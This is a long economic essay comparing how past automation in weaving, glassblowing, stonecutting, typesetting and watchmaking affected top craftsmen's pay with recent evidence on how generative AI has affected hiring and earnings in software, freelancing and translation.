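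The rest of the fall in weavers' pay probably came from overcrowding and the end of the boom after the Napoleonic Wars. Plain weaving was easy to learn and a loom cost little, so the high pay of the 1790s drew in thousands, including former spinners. Much of the pay weavers lost had come from good luck rather than unusual skill, so cotton weaving is a weaker test of what happens to master craftsmen than its fame suggests. Power looms mattered more after 1820, as their number rose to at least 100,000 by 1833, and they explain why pay never recovered.

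Few of the weavers left quickly. Some disliked factory discipline, and Lancashire had little other work until the mills expanded in the 1820s. Cotton still had more than 200,000 hand weavers in the early 1830s. By Wood's count, the number then fell to about 43,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862. By the middle of the century, building labourers earned three or four times as much as the remaining hand weavers, so those who held on had not become a small, well-paid elite.

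### The refuge in fine cloth

Average earnings don't show whether a few masters did well. In weaving, the most likely to do so were those who made fine muslins and cloth with woven patterns. Power looms began with coarse calico and had reached medium cloth for printing by about 1820, but the finer and patterned cloths stayed with hand weavers for longer. If the hardest skills become more valuable when machines take over the easy work, these weavers' earnings should have risen relative to those of other weavers.

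Pay also fell for weavers of muslin, a light cotton cloth, even though the power looms then in use could weave only much coarser cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce the piece rates for muslin at Bolton from 1795 to 1820, which drop clearly after 1800. The most likely reason is that weavers of plain cloth could learn to weave muslin, so crowding in plain weaving spread to muslin.

The finest silk weaving took longer to learn, and the records contain more about its best weavers. In Coventry, ribbon weavers' weekly pay fell from 18s 1½d in 1819 to 10s 10d in 1829. Even weavers of patterned ribbons earned only about 10 shillings a week in 1822, according to Victoria County History's *The City of Coventry* (1969).

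In Spitalfields, the centre of London's silk trade, magistrates fixed weavers' wages from 1773 to 1824. Employers petitioned Parliament in 1823 to repeal these rules, complaining that they had to pay the same for good work and bad. They had reason to exaggerate, but a fixed rate does hold down the best workers' pay along with everyone else's. After the repeal, employers could pay more for superior skill. Thomas Heath, whom many people in the trade considered one of its most skilful weavers, later gave a government inquiry a full list of his earnings over 430 weeks. He averaged 15 shillings a week, or about 11s 6d after expenses. Twenty weavers of plain silk averaged 8s 6d. Heath earned about a third more than these ordinary weavers, and all of them were poor.

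The gap was somewhat wider in Lyon, the capital of the European silk trade. Peaucelle (2009), in *Des gouvernements libéraux face à des conflits sociaux*, puts an ordinary journeyman's pay there in 1831 at 0.9 to 1.2 francs a day. Weavers working on a large royal order for velvets, damasks and brocades averaged about 1.75 francs, one and a half to two times as much. Peaucelle adds that the most skilled weavers worked faster and had steadier employment, an advantage that daily rates leave out. The least skilled were the first to lose their jobs.

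Fine work lasted a long time. In 1831–32 the Spitalfields district had 14,000 to 17,000 silk looms, and in 1846 its weavers were still making showpieces to rival those of Lyon. By 1901 all of London had 548 silk weavers, 48 of them employers, according to Victoria County History's *Industries* (1911). A skilled man who started in the 1820s could have spent his whole working life at the loom, earning modestly more than weavers whose pay was falling.

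Low pay kept some plain weavers at their handlooms too. In Ulster, weavers still made linen by hand in the 1840s, although a power loom for cotton needed only slight changes to weave it. A man there would weave for a shilling a day, so a power loom wasn't worth buying. Wages rose after the famine of the 1840s, and power looms then came into use.

### What mill weavers had to learn

Women took most of the new jobs, which required skills of their own. In 1902 an American mill weaver tended seven or eight looms at once and produced over 25 times as much cloth an hour as a hand weaver had a century earlier. In *More Machines or Better Machines?*, Bessen (2008) calculated how much of this gain each invention could explain. When mills first adopted them, the inventions saved only a little more labour than capital. Much of the later saving in labour came from weavers learning on the job.

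The machines kept stopping because threads broke and shuttles ran out of yarn or flew off the loom, and changes in humidity also disrupted the work. Output therefore depended on the share of time a loom was running, which Bessen calls its utilisation. If a loom could weave four yards an hour without stopping, a weaver who kept it running three quarters of the time would produce three yards an hour. A new weaver might manage only 20 per cent, or 0.8 yards, because she took longer over each job, caused faults and noticed them too late.

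The difference between a beginner and an experienced weaver was therefore large, almost four to one in this example. But many women could become experienced weavers, since mills taught the skill on the job, and no weaver could get more from a loom than it produced running continuously. Experienced weavers differed mainly in how many looms they could mind. At the Hyde mill in 1890, a weaver with three looms earned 17s 3d a week and one with four earned 22s 6d, about 30 per cent more.

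At the same mill, pay rose much more slowly than output between 1814 and 1890. In 1814 each weaver produced about 131 yards a week and earned 14 shillings. By 1832 the rate per yard had fallen by more than half, and weavers earned 12 shillings a week, though for 72 hours instead of 80. By 1890 each weaver produced 540 yards a week, about four times as much as in 1814, and earned 25% to 60% more. Customers received much of the difference as cheaper cloth.

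Allen uses a wage of 11 shillings a week for mill weavers in 1818. Two years later the average hand weaver earned 8s 3d. Mill weaving had come to pay more than hand weaving, but it paid little more than half what hand weavers had earned in 1806.

### The story of the Jacquard loom

Writers on AI sometimes quote figures about silk weaving. In the version that Willison, a software developer, put on his blog, a hand weaver earned 30 shillings a week around 1800 and only about 5 by the 1830s, while the operator of a Jacquard loom earned 15 shillings and was twelve times as productive. The figures, given without a source, are meant to show that even the skilled people who run the machine end up earning less.

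Joseph Marie Jacquard's loom attachment used punched cards to lift the right threads for each line of a pattern. It removed the need for the helper who had pulled cords to lift them, and for much of the skill. The Victoria County History reports that at Spitalfields only the best weavers had been able to make elaborate brocades, and only with immense labour. It says that with the new loom, people of ordinary skill could weave the most beautiful designs with little more effort than plain cloth.

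A fall from 30 shillings to 5 looks much more like what happened in cotton weaving than in silk. Cotton weavers told a parliamentary committee in 1835 that they had earned nearly 27 shillings around 1800, and Wood's series gives 6s 3d for 1830. Journeyman silk weavers in Lyon did earn about 5 shillings a week in 1831 (0.9 to 1.2 francs a day, or 4s 3d to 5s 9d for six days), but most of Lyon's output was plain cloth, which didn't need Jacquard's cards.

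No earnings in these records match the 15 shillings. The weavers on the royal order in Lyon earned the equivalent of 8s 4d a week. A master there who kept five looms busy made nearly 14 shillings, but he earned part of that by employing other people. The twelvefold gain in output also seems to come from a different machine, the cotton power loom. A boy minding two power looms in the mid-1820s could make up to fifteen times as much cotton cloth as a hand weaver. The Jacquard loom's gain depended on the pattern, since it saved a great deal of work on a brocade and none on a plain taffeta.

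The dates don't fit in London either. Jacquard looms reached Spitalfields in the 1820s, and the district had only 100 of them in 1831–32, so they can't have been the main cause of low pay among weavers on more than 14,000 other looms. *The Industrial Revolution* attributes the silk weavers' distress after 1824 to the end of protection against foreign goods, overcrowding, competition from women and foreign weavers, and the power loom. In Lyon, merchants paid about half as much for a plain taffeta in 1832 as they had twenty years earlier. Punched cards don't explain that drop, though other new methods may explain part of it.

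The story is basically right about one kind of skill. The Jacquard loom automated the hard part of pattern weaving and left the rest to workers. Autor and Thompson's model predicts that this kind of automation brings in more workers and lowers pay for the old experts. But the figures cited with the story are weak evidence of what the operators earned.

### Bottle blowers and stonecutters

American bottle blowers were more plausibly an elite than cotton weavers. Wheeler (1911), in *The Passing of the Glass Blower*, an article in a socialist magazine, called the bottle blower the "aristocrat" of the labour world, with high wages, short hours and working rules that his own union wrote and enforced. Wheeler sympathised with the union and was describing a better time that had passed, so the account may be slightly too favourable.

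The first machines did not harm glass blowers. From 1898 manufacturers installed semi-automatic machines that needed two skilled men, one to gather the molten glass and one to press and blow it. The pair could make 4,300 quart jars a day, while a team of three hand blowers could make 3,600. By 1905 about 250 of these machines were doing the work of 1,500 blowers, a quarter of the trade in 1897. Yet Barnett found that the number of hand blowers grew from about 6,000 to 9,000 over the same years.

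The blowers were lucky in two ways. The machines could make only wide-mouthed jars and bottles, so blowers could move to beer and medicine bottles, though many who had specialised in fruit jars found the change hard. Americans were also buying far more bottles, and output rose by nearly half between 1899 and 1904. Barnett thought lower prices had little to do with this growth. A bottle is a small part of the cost of a beer, so making bottles cheaper increases beer sales very little.

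The hand blowers' good fortune ended with the Owens machine, which spread from 1905. It gathered the glass and shaped the bottle with workers only supervising, so its output didn't depend on their speed or skill. By 1917 about 2,000 hand blowers were left, down from 9,000. To earn together what the 9,000 had earned, each would have needed four and a half times the old pay. Buyers had no reason to pay that much, because the machine made the same bottle for less.

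One former blower, Michael Owens, did gain from the change, but as a businessman and the inventor who built the machine. According to Bunk's *The Owens Machines*, he started shovelling coal into a glass furnace at ten and became a blower at fifteen. By his thirties he was a factory superintendent, and the firm's owner, Edward Libbey, paid for his experiments.

Stonecutters had a similar experience, without the initial boom. From about 1895 American stoneyards bought planing machines that could smooth building stone and cut simple mouldings. By 1915 about 1,000 of these machines did the work of 7,000 or 8,000 people with chisels. Barnett estimates that planers and other new tools had by then displaced about half of the craft, which had 20,000 to 25,000 workers in 1900. Cut stone became much cheaper, but builders were turning to concrete and terracotta, so total sales of building stone hardly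 grew.

Stone yards first had labourers run the planers. In Chicago the stonecutters' union struck to get its own members on the machines, then forced employers to keep two hand cutters for each planer, and finally had every planer in the city shut down from June 1899 until a strike the following year. The cutters who remained still did small pieces and whatever the planer couldn't reach. This harder work should have become more valuable, but about half the old workforce was looking for jobs, so employers had plenty of people to choose from.

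### Typesetters, who kept the machine

The Linotype did less harm to typesetters than the Owens machine did to glassblowers. Barnett estimated that the machines in use at the start of 1904 did work that would have taken 36,000 hand compositors, but the actual job losses were far smaller, and most of the new jobs went to members of the same craft.

Demand was part of the reason. Newspapers had been filling space with ready-made printing plates because setting type by hand was so expensive, and they stopped once typesetting became cheap. They also printed more pages, and their editors discarded set type more freely. The amount of printing therefore grew, whereas drink sales had hardly risen when bottles became cheaper.

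The other part was the machine itself. An operator needed everything a hand compositor knew except where each letter lay in the case, and had to use that knowledge faster. Output rose in direct proportion to the operator's skill, the reverse of what happened with the Owens machine. Publishers in several cities tried unskilled operators and gave up. The printers' union insisted on trained printers, but non-union offices and publishers in other countries chose them too. In 1904 women held about 5 per cent of the machine jobs in the United States and Canada, although they were about 15 per cent of America's printers and compositors.

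The union still influenced who benefited. It kept apprentices off the machines for years so that displaced men could learn first. Its local branches agreed lower temporary wages for learners, and some bought or rented machines for members to practise on. This protected printers already in the trade, except older men who could not reach the required speed.

The earnings of the fastest operators are harder to establish. Operators moved from piece rates to a weekly wage, with the union's scale as the minimum. In 1903 the New York union told arbitrators that half the city's newspaper operators earned more than the scale, and Chicago's papers paid a bonus for output above a fixed amount. The union distrusted bonuses, banning them in 1893, dropping the ban a year later and restoring part of it in 1902. It also forbade members to enter speed contests, in case employers got an exaggerated idea of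 what a normal person could do. Barnett thought such rules did little to slow anyone down, but a weekly wage with extras probably allowed smaller differences in earnings between the fastest operators and the rest than piece rates did.

The arrangement lasted about as long as the Linotype. In the 1970s computers took over the casting of lines and much of the other work. A typist could now do what remained, so the skill that had kept its value when the Linotype was introduced lost it. *The New York Times* set its last pages by Linotype in 1978.

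### Watches and glass as luxuries

Mechanical watchmaking is the best evidence for the opposite view. Quartz watches went on sale at the end of the 1960s and were soon more accurate and far cheaper than mechanical ones. Employment in the Swiss industry fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to just over 30,000 in the mid-1980s. Mechanical watches then returned as luxury goods. By the early 2020s they made up less than half of the watches Switzerland exported but about four fifths of their value, and the industry employed around 65,000 people.

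Customers valued craft skill more after a machine made it unnecessary, as the argument for concentration predicts. But most of the money didn't go to the people with the skill. Swiss watch exports were worth about 27 billion francs in 2023, or roughly 400,000 francs for each person in the industry. The median full-time wage in Switzerland was a little over 80,000 francs a year. If watch workers earned that on average, their pay would be about a fifth of the export value. The rest went to the firms, which had to pay for gold, steel, machinery, rent and advertising out of it.

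In Swiss watchmaking, sales are concentrated among a few brands. Analysts estimate that Rolex alone accounts for about 30 per cent of Swiss watch sales. A foundation owns Rolex, and a few luxury groups, such as Swatch Group, Richemont and LVMH, own many of the other famous brands. Watchmakers at these firms work under the firm's name and can't take its customers with them to a new job. Rival firms that need the same skill can bid up wages, but they are paying for training rather than personal fame.

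A few independent watchmakers sell under their own names. Philippe Dufour, perhaps the most admired of them, prospered after watchmaking was mechanised, but he could not serve many buyers. He made only about 200 of his best-known watch, the Simplicity. Some of these have since sold at auction for several times what he charged, but the collectors who owned them kept most of the gain and Dufour received none of it.

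Hand-blown glass came back in a similar way. In 1962 Harvey Littleton, a potter and teacher, ran two workshops at the Toledo Museum of Art to show that an artist could melt and blow glass in a small studio. The movement that followed made some glass artists famous. The best known, Dale Chihuly, stopped blowing glass himself after injuries in the 1970s and has since directed teams who make the pieces to his designs. His income depends on his reputation and his workshop, and the blowers who work for him do the most difficult manual work.

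Both revivals produced a few high earners. Unlike buyers of calico, beer bottles and the other goods above, buyers in these revivals wanted to know who had made each piece. Both revivals also began after most of the old workforce had gone, so few of the people who lost their jobs to machines benefited from the return of handwork.

### The crafts compared, and the share at the top

| Craft | How many remained | Ordinary pay | The best workers | Who took the new jobs |
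|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cotton hand weavers | 240,000 in 1820, about 3,000 in 1862 | 20s a week in 1806, 6s 3d in 1830 | Rates for fine muslin also fell after 1800 | Mostly women, at about 11s a week in 1818 |
| London silk weavers | 14,000–17,000 looms in 1831–32, 548 weavers in 1901 | About 8s 6d a week for plain work in the 1830s | 11s 6d for one of the most skilful | For patterned silk, weavers of ordinary skill |
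| American bottle blowers | 9,000 in 1905, about 2,000 in 1917 | High before the Owens machine | One became its inventor | Attendants who supervised the machine |
| American typesetters | A third fewer in 15 New York offices at first; mechanised newspapers had recovered by about 1900 | The old day's pay or slightly more, for eight hours instead of ten | Half of New York's newspaper operators above the union scale | Trained printers |
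| Swiss watch workers | 90,000 in 1970, just over 30,000 in the mid-1980s, about 65,000 in the 2020s | An employee's wage | A few independent makers with famous names | Workers at the surviving and revived brands |

None of these records gives the share of a craft's earnings that went to its best-paid tenth. They give piece rates but not how many pieces each person made, and union scales give only minimum pay. Allen notes that the historians who collected hand weavers' earnings usually wrote down what a "good" or an "ordinary" weaver earned, which leaves out the exceptional and the worst weavers.

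The gaps in pay still allow a rough estimate of the top tenth's share of earnings. If a tenth of Spitalfields weavers had earned as much as Thomas Heath and the rest as much as the plain weavers, the top tenth would have received about 13 per cent of the pay. If the best tenth of typesetters before the Linotype had all set the "wonderful" 1,700 ems an hour and everybody else 1,000, piece rates would have given the best tenth 16 per cent. Both figures assume that everyone worked the same hours, and steadier employment for the best workers would raise them.

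A better calculation is possible for Lyon, because Peaucelle shows how a weaving workshop there divided its income. In 1831 the city had about 8,000 master weavers, who owned looms, and 30,000 journeymen, who worked on them. The weavers proposed a minimum price for common taffeta of 0.60 francs per ell (a little over a metre), and a weaver made about four ells a day. At that price a day's cloth brought in 2.40 francs, and by custom the journeyman got half, or 1.20. The master kept the other half and spent 0.86 on running the loom, which left him 0.34 per journeyman. He also wove at one loom himself, which earned him 1.54 francs after the same expense. A master with the average number of journeymen, between three and four, therefore made about 2.80 francs a day.

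On those figures the masters, who were 21 per cent of the craft, received about 38 per cent of its earnings, the most unequal division in any of these records. Their larger share came from owning looms as well as from skill, and it depended on the price merchants paid for cloth. Before the weavers won their minimum price, some merchants were paying only 0.40 to 0.45 francs an ell. At 0.43 francs, a master made no profit on other people's work, he and his journeymen each earned 0.86 francs a day, and the masters' share fell to 21 per cent. Low prices hurt the masters most because they had to pay for the looms whatever the cloth sold for.

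The larger incomes went to people outside the craft, the roughly 1,400 merchants who bought the silk, gave out the work and sold the cloth. After paying for materials and weaving, they had about 15 million francs a year between them, or some 10,700 each, to cover their expenses and profit. Peaucelle puts a weaver's average pay at about 250 francs a year.

The widest pay ratio in these records is 2.4, between a Lyon master with five looms and his journeymen. For a top tenth to take half of the earnings, its members would have to earn nine times as much as the other workers on average. A few weavers or typesetters may have earned far more than any source reports, but a top tenth that rich would have been hard for union officials and parliamentary inquiries to miss. They could easily have missed people who grew rich by leaving the trade, such as Michael Owens, who would have dropped out of Barnett's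 counts of bottle blowers long before he built his machine.

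## Jobs and pay in software, translation and design since 2022

Records of today's crafts are far better than those of the silk trade. Economists have used millions of entries from payroll companies, job sites and freelance platforms to trace what followed the release of image generators in spring 2022 and ChatGPT that November. But most of these records give averages for an age group, a level of seniority or a whole occupation. They rarely show how pay is divided among people who do the same job, which is what the winner-take-most claim is about.

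### Three reasons for higher average pay

Suppose a firm has ten developers, five juniors who earn 100 each and five seniors who earn 150 each. Over a few years, their average pay rises from 125 to 150. The firm may have raised all five seniors to 200, because experienced people get more out of AI tools. It may instead have moved one junior and one senior to a team that builds AI products and paid each of them 125 more, because few people can do that work. Or it may have given its best developer a raise of 250 and everyone else nothing.

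| | Average pay | Best-paid developer | That person's share of all pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 125 | 150 | 12% |
| Premium for seniority | 150 | 200 | 13% |
| Premium for working on AI | 150 | 275 | 18% |
| Premium for the best developer | 150 | 400 | 27% |

Only a pay premium for the best developers fits the argument that a few masters take most of the rewards. A seniority premium can be large without concentrating pay much, because many people share it. A premium for AI work goes to people who moved to a different kind of work, whether or not they had kept the hardest skills of their old job.

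### Beginners and seniors in software

The Burning Glass Institute and the nonprofit Girls Who Code analysed tens of millions of American job advertisements, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports their main figures in *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut*. Between early 2022 and early 2026, the share of software-developer advertisements that asked for two years' experience or less fell from 19.3 to 14.1 per cent, while the share that asked for ten years or more rose from 10.7 to 15.9 per cent. The number of advertisements for beginners has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since ChatGPT's release, although the total number of developers employed has grown since 2023.

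Advertised pay rose at both levels, and faster for seniors:

| Median advertised pay | Early 2022 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior developers | $137,000 | $173,000 | +26% |
| Entry-level developers | about $95,000 | about $114,000 | +20% |
| Senior pay as a multiple of entry-level pay | 1.44 | 1.52 | |

Consumer prices rose by roughly 15 per cent over those four years, so senior pay rose about 10 per cent in real terms and entry-level pay about 4 per cent. Entry-level pay peaked at around $118,000 in late 2025 and has since slipped.

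The pay gap therefore widened slightly, and pay offers changed much less than who gets hired. If a tenth of developers earned the senior figure and the rest earned the entry-level one, that tenth's share of all pay would have risen from 13.8 per cent in 2022 to 14.4 per cent in 2026.

The job site Indeed found a similar shift across all the American occupations most exposed to AI. According to *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (Duprey 2026), the entry-level share of job advertisements in those occupations fell from 29 to 10 per cent between 2021 and 2026, while the senior share rose from 22 to 47 per cent. Advertised pay in those occupations has risen by about 46 per cent since the start of 2021, compared with 25 per cent in the least exposed jobs, such as nursing and cleaning.

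Part of that rise comes from a shift in the mix of jobs towards more senior ones. If entry-level jobs paid 100, middle ones 125 and senior ones 150 throughout, moving from Indeed's 2021 mix of jobs to its 2026 mix would still raise average advertised pay by 9 per cent. Indeed's economists found that exposed jobs have carried a pay premium of about 5.7 per cent since ChatGPT's release, which shrinks to about 2.4 per cent when they compare jobs of the same seniority.

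Duprey concludes that most of the premium rewards experience in directing AI systems. The figures don't establish this, because an employer who stops advertising junior jobs raises average advertised pay even without offering seniors more. Better evidence for a seniority premium is that advertised pay for senior jobs rose by 45 per cent in exposed occupations and by 28 per cent elsewhere. But seniors in exposed work may have gained for reasons other than their years of experience, and advertised pay for exposed jobs of all levels rose by at least as much.

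The timing also raises doubts about the usual explanation for the shift toward experienced workers. Duprey credits recent coding agents, which let one experienced engineer supervise work that used to need a small team of juniors. In the Burning Glass data, however, advertisements for experienced workers had overtaken those for beginners by early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release and well over a year before coding agents reached a mass market. Agents therefore can't have started the shift, though they may have sustained it.

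Another Indeed analysis, reported by HR Dive, found that advertised pay for hourly jobs fell in nearly all technical fields, including software development, while salaried jobs did better.

### Workers aged 22 to 25

Payrolls measure whom employers actually employ, unlike advertisements, which measure what employers are looking for. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the American payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up or take over, and divided them into five groups.

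Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three groups it rose by about 10 per cent. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

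Firms reduced young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI by hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing more. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its chatbot, Claude, to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed whole tasks to Claude, and held steady or grew where they mostly worked through tasks with it.

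Pay changed much less than employment. For workers who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, at every age. Older new hires started on modestly higher pay in more exposed jobs, while young hires' starting pay had no clear link to exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may be slow to change wages, or that AI removes both easy and hard tasks and the effects on pay cancel out, as Autor and Thompson's model allows.

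Young software developers are an unexpected partial exception. After ChatGPT's release, base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older ones, though the difference had shrunk by 2026. The faster growth may have occurred because firms cut back most on their lowest-paid recruits, which would raise the average pay of the young developers who remained.

The payroll records therefore show that experienced workers have a large advantage in getting and keeping work, but hardly any new advantage in base pay. The advertisements show some advantage in pay too. Both can be right, because advertised salaries are for new hires and most people on a payroll were hired earlier. People Matters' *New AI hires earn more while existing employees see little pay growth* describes a 2026 Indeed survey that fits this explanation. Most employers said they offered higher salaries to people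 with AI skills, but more than half of the employees in exposed roles said their own earnings had stagnated or fallen over the past year.

### Pay for working on AI itself

The largest sums go to people who build AI. In mid-2025, Meta was rumoured to be offering packages worth $100 million to attract AI researchers. The Economist's *The developing divide as superstar coders are raking it in* reported at the time that median pay for American developers with at least five years' experience was more than $400,000 at AI laboratories such as OpenAI and at certain hedge funds, close to $300,000 at technology giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and around $180,000 at most other companies.

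The people in these tiers have similar experience but different employers, so seniority doesn't explain the gap. The pattern resembles assignment models, in which the most talented workers are matched with the largest firms. A better way to train a model can be used on every machine at no extra effort, so it saves more at a firm with more machines. If a laboratory owns $10 billion worth of computing equipment, a researcher who makes it 1 per cent more efficient saves the equivalent of $100 million. The same improvement at a small company might save a few thousand dollars.

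The pay of top AI researchers is the clearest superstar effect in the software industry, but it applies to very few people. One recruiter told The Economist that only a few hundred people in the world could develop the most advanced models. If 300 of them worked in the United States and each received $100 million over four years, far more than most researchers are likely to get, together they would earn $7.5 billion a year. The country's 1.7 million or so software developers earn roughly $240 billion a year, so about one developer in 5,700 would receive 3 per cent of the total. Earnings would be much more concentrated at the very top, but the share going to the best-paid tenth would rise by less than three percentage points.

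These researchers earn so much because firms are spending heavily on a new product. Their pay could be just as high if AI had never been used to write code, as long as customers wanted it for something else. Their earnings therefore also do not show what happens to the most skilled workers in a craft when machines take over the routine part.

Less famous specialists receive a smaller premium. Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech salaries are rising, but there’s a growing rift*, reports figures from the recruitment firm Michael Page for the year to September 2026. The top salary for an AI or data architect in London rose by 20 per cent, while pay rose by about 11 per cent for heads of AI and about 8 per cent for machine-learning engineers.

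This premium is difficult to measure from job advertisements because an advertisement that mentions AI isn't necessarily for a job in AI. Indeed Hiring Lab found that since mid-2023, technology advertisements that mention AI have followed a different path from technology advertisements as a whole. But according to Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026), about one American job listing in 25 now refers to AI, and about a quarter of these do so only for show, for example by calling the employer an "AI-first company".

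### The best people in the same job

None of these sources can show whether the pay gap is growing between the best developer in a team and colleagues with the same title and experience. Employers set advertised salaries before they know whom they will hire, so an advertisement can offer more for seniority or a specialism but not for being the best person in the team. The ADP records do cover individuals, but only their base pay, so they omit the bonuses and shares that technology firms usually use to reward people they are afraid to lose. Medians for a tier of employers don't show what the highest earners in that tier make.

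The evidence from software neither confirms nor rules out a growing premium for the best people in ordinary programming jobs. It does support a strong preference for experienced workers, a modest premium for seniority in advertised pay, and a large premium for a small number of AI specialists. A proper test for a growing premium would compare the total pay, including shares, of the top tenth and the middle of workers at the same level of the same firm each year. Technology firms have this data but don't publish it.

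### Freelance writers, translators and designers

Freelance platforms come closer to meeting that test because they record each person's jobs, earnings and reputation. Freelance work should also respond to AI sooner than ordinary employment. Employment contracts are rigid, and employees do many different tasks, only some of which AI can do, according to a Brookings article by economists who ran one of the main freelance studies. A client on a freelance site buys one task at a time and can stop at once.

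For *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Hui, Reshef and Zhou collected the work histories of about 80,000 people on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared freelancers who write, edit and proofread with freelancers in less affected fields, before and after ChatGPT's release. They did the same for designers, image editors and artists, before and after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney arrived.

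| | Writers and editors, after ChatGPT | Designers and artists, after image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per month | −2.0% | −2.1% |
| Monthly earnings | −5.2% | −5.2% |

The two groups did different work and encountered the new technology at different times, so the close match between them is less likely to be a coincidence. Writers and editors were also 1.2 percentage points less likely to get any new job in a given month, a drop of about a tenth from the usual rate.

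Hui and colleagues then checked whether a good record protected freelancers. They looked at the number of past jobs, past earnings, the skill level past clients had asked for, success rates, hourly rates and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. None of these reduced the losses, and on several measures the stronger freelancers lost more, although many of the differences could be due to chance.

Hui and colleagues write that each 1 per cent of additional past earnings went with a further 1.7 per cent fall in a writer's monthly income, and INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, an announcement by the journal's publisher, repeats the figure. Read literally, this means that a writer who had earned 10 per cent more than a colleague would lose about a further 17 per cent of monthly income, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 5.2 per cent. The study measures other incomes on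 a logarithmic scale. If it does the same here, the further 1.7 per cent fall applies to a writer who had earned about 2.7 times as much as a colleague, and one who had earned ten times as much would lose about a further 4 per cent.

That smaller effect would hardly change how earnings are divided. Suppose the top tenth of writers each earn ten times as much as each of the others, and so receive 53 per cent of the total. If they lost 9 per cent of their earnings and everyone else lost 5 per cent, their share would fall to 52 per cent. A platform can therefore already be close to winner-take-most for reasons unrelated to AI, while AI very slightly reduces the concentration of earnings.

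Hui and colleagues offer several explanations. Weaker freelancers may have gained more from using AI themselves, as the experiments on novices would suggest. Strong freelancers may do the kinds of jobs that AI replaces most easily. They also charge more and did not cut their prices much when a nearly free substitute appeared. The data don't show who used AI or what clients had asked for, so they can't separate these explanations.

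The study is also limited to people who still had an active profile in April 2023, so it misses anyone who had given up by then, and it doesn't count work that freelancers found elsewhere. It covers only about a year after the first image generators and five months after ChatGPT's release, when the tools were far weaker than they are now.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) reviews studies of freelance work and finds that they generally report lower demand or earnings in work that is easy to automate, such as writing and translation. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, for instance, found that advertisements for writing, coding and similar work fell by 21 per cent within eight months of ChatGPT's release, relative to work that depends on manual skill. Advertisements for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived.

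Translators had faced this competition earlier. Hui and colleagues cite a study by Yilmaz and co-authors, which found that Google's machine translation reduced translators' employment, especially for tasks with an analytical element. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, about a quarter of illustrators and more than a third of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, so these proportions could be too high for the two professions as a whole.

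Some specialists have gained. Ole Teutloff and co-authors sorted advertisements on a freelance platform into 116 kinds of skill. After ChatGPT's release, demand for skills that it could replace, including writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 per cent relative to the earlier trend. Demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 per cent, and demand for people who could build chatbots nearly tripled. In the fields that AI was expected to help, demand for novices generally fell. The gains went to people who could build AI tools, and somewhat favoured experienced workers. Nothing suggests that the best translators or essay writers shared in them.

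### Average earnings in Denmark and the United States

Other researchers have found almost no effect on pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) report in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* that the Danish study found no significant effect on earnings or hours, although productivity had risen. The Danish estimates rule out average effects on earnings of more than about 1 per cent.

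The Danish study has an advantage over most American ones, because Humlum and Vestergaard asked people whether they used AI instead of inferring it from their occupation. But their surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, when people used chatbots and few had agents. They also surveyed people who already had jobs, whose earnings would hardly show it if Danish firms had hired fewer beginners, as American firms did. And an average effect of zero could hide gains for the best workers that were roughly offset by losses for the rest.

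Chen and colleagues used a monthly American household survey to compare occupations with above-average exposure to AI against a weighted mix of other occupations that had followed a similar path before ChatGPT. By August 2025, weekly earnings had risen by $89 more (in 2010 prices) in the exposed occupations, and unemployment had barely changed.

A change in the survey may account for part of this. Until April 2024 it capped recorded earnings at $2,884 a week (about $150,000 a year). Since then it has recorded the highest earners at the average for the top 3 per cent. The sharp rise in exposed occupations came in 2024 and 2025, and these occupations generally pay more, so the new rule would raise their measured earnings even if nobody's pay had changed.

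### Interest rates, the pandemic boom and remote work

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when borrowing became expensive. Layoffs peaked in early 2023, according to The Economist, which was too soon for AI to have done much, although in the magazine's view AI is also reducing the need for programmers. InContext's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?* found that advertisements for jobs exposed to AI had also begun to fall in Indiana before ChatGPT's release, possibly because the pandemic hiring surge was ending. Shrinidhi Rao, who worked on the Burning Glass study, accepts that overhiring explains some of the drop in beginner jobs, but she doesn't think it explains the size of the drop or why beginner jobs also fell for paralegals and marketing assistants.

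Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these causes. Using a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, they measured how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth since November 2022. They then adjusted for other differences between the occupations.

| Difference allowed for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
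| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points (could be chance) |

Accounting for jobs' sensitivity to interest rates doesn't change the gap, mainly because the most sensitive jobs, such as those in construction, are little exposed to AI. But that sensitivity was measured before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so the measure may miss how much the 2022 rate increases hurt office work. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the gap, which suggests that a slump after the software boom isn't the whole explanation.

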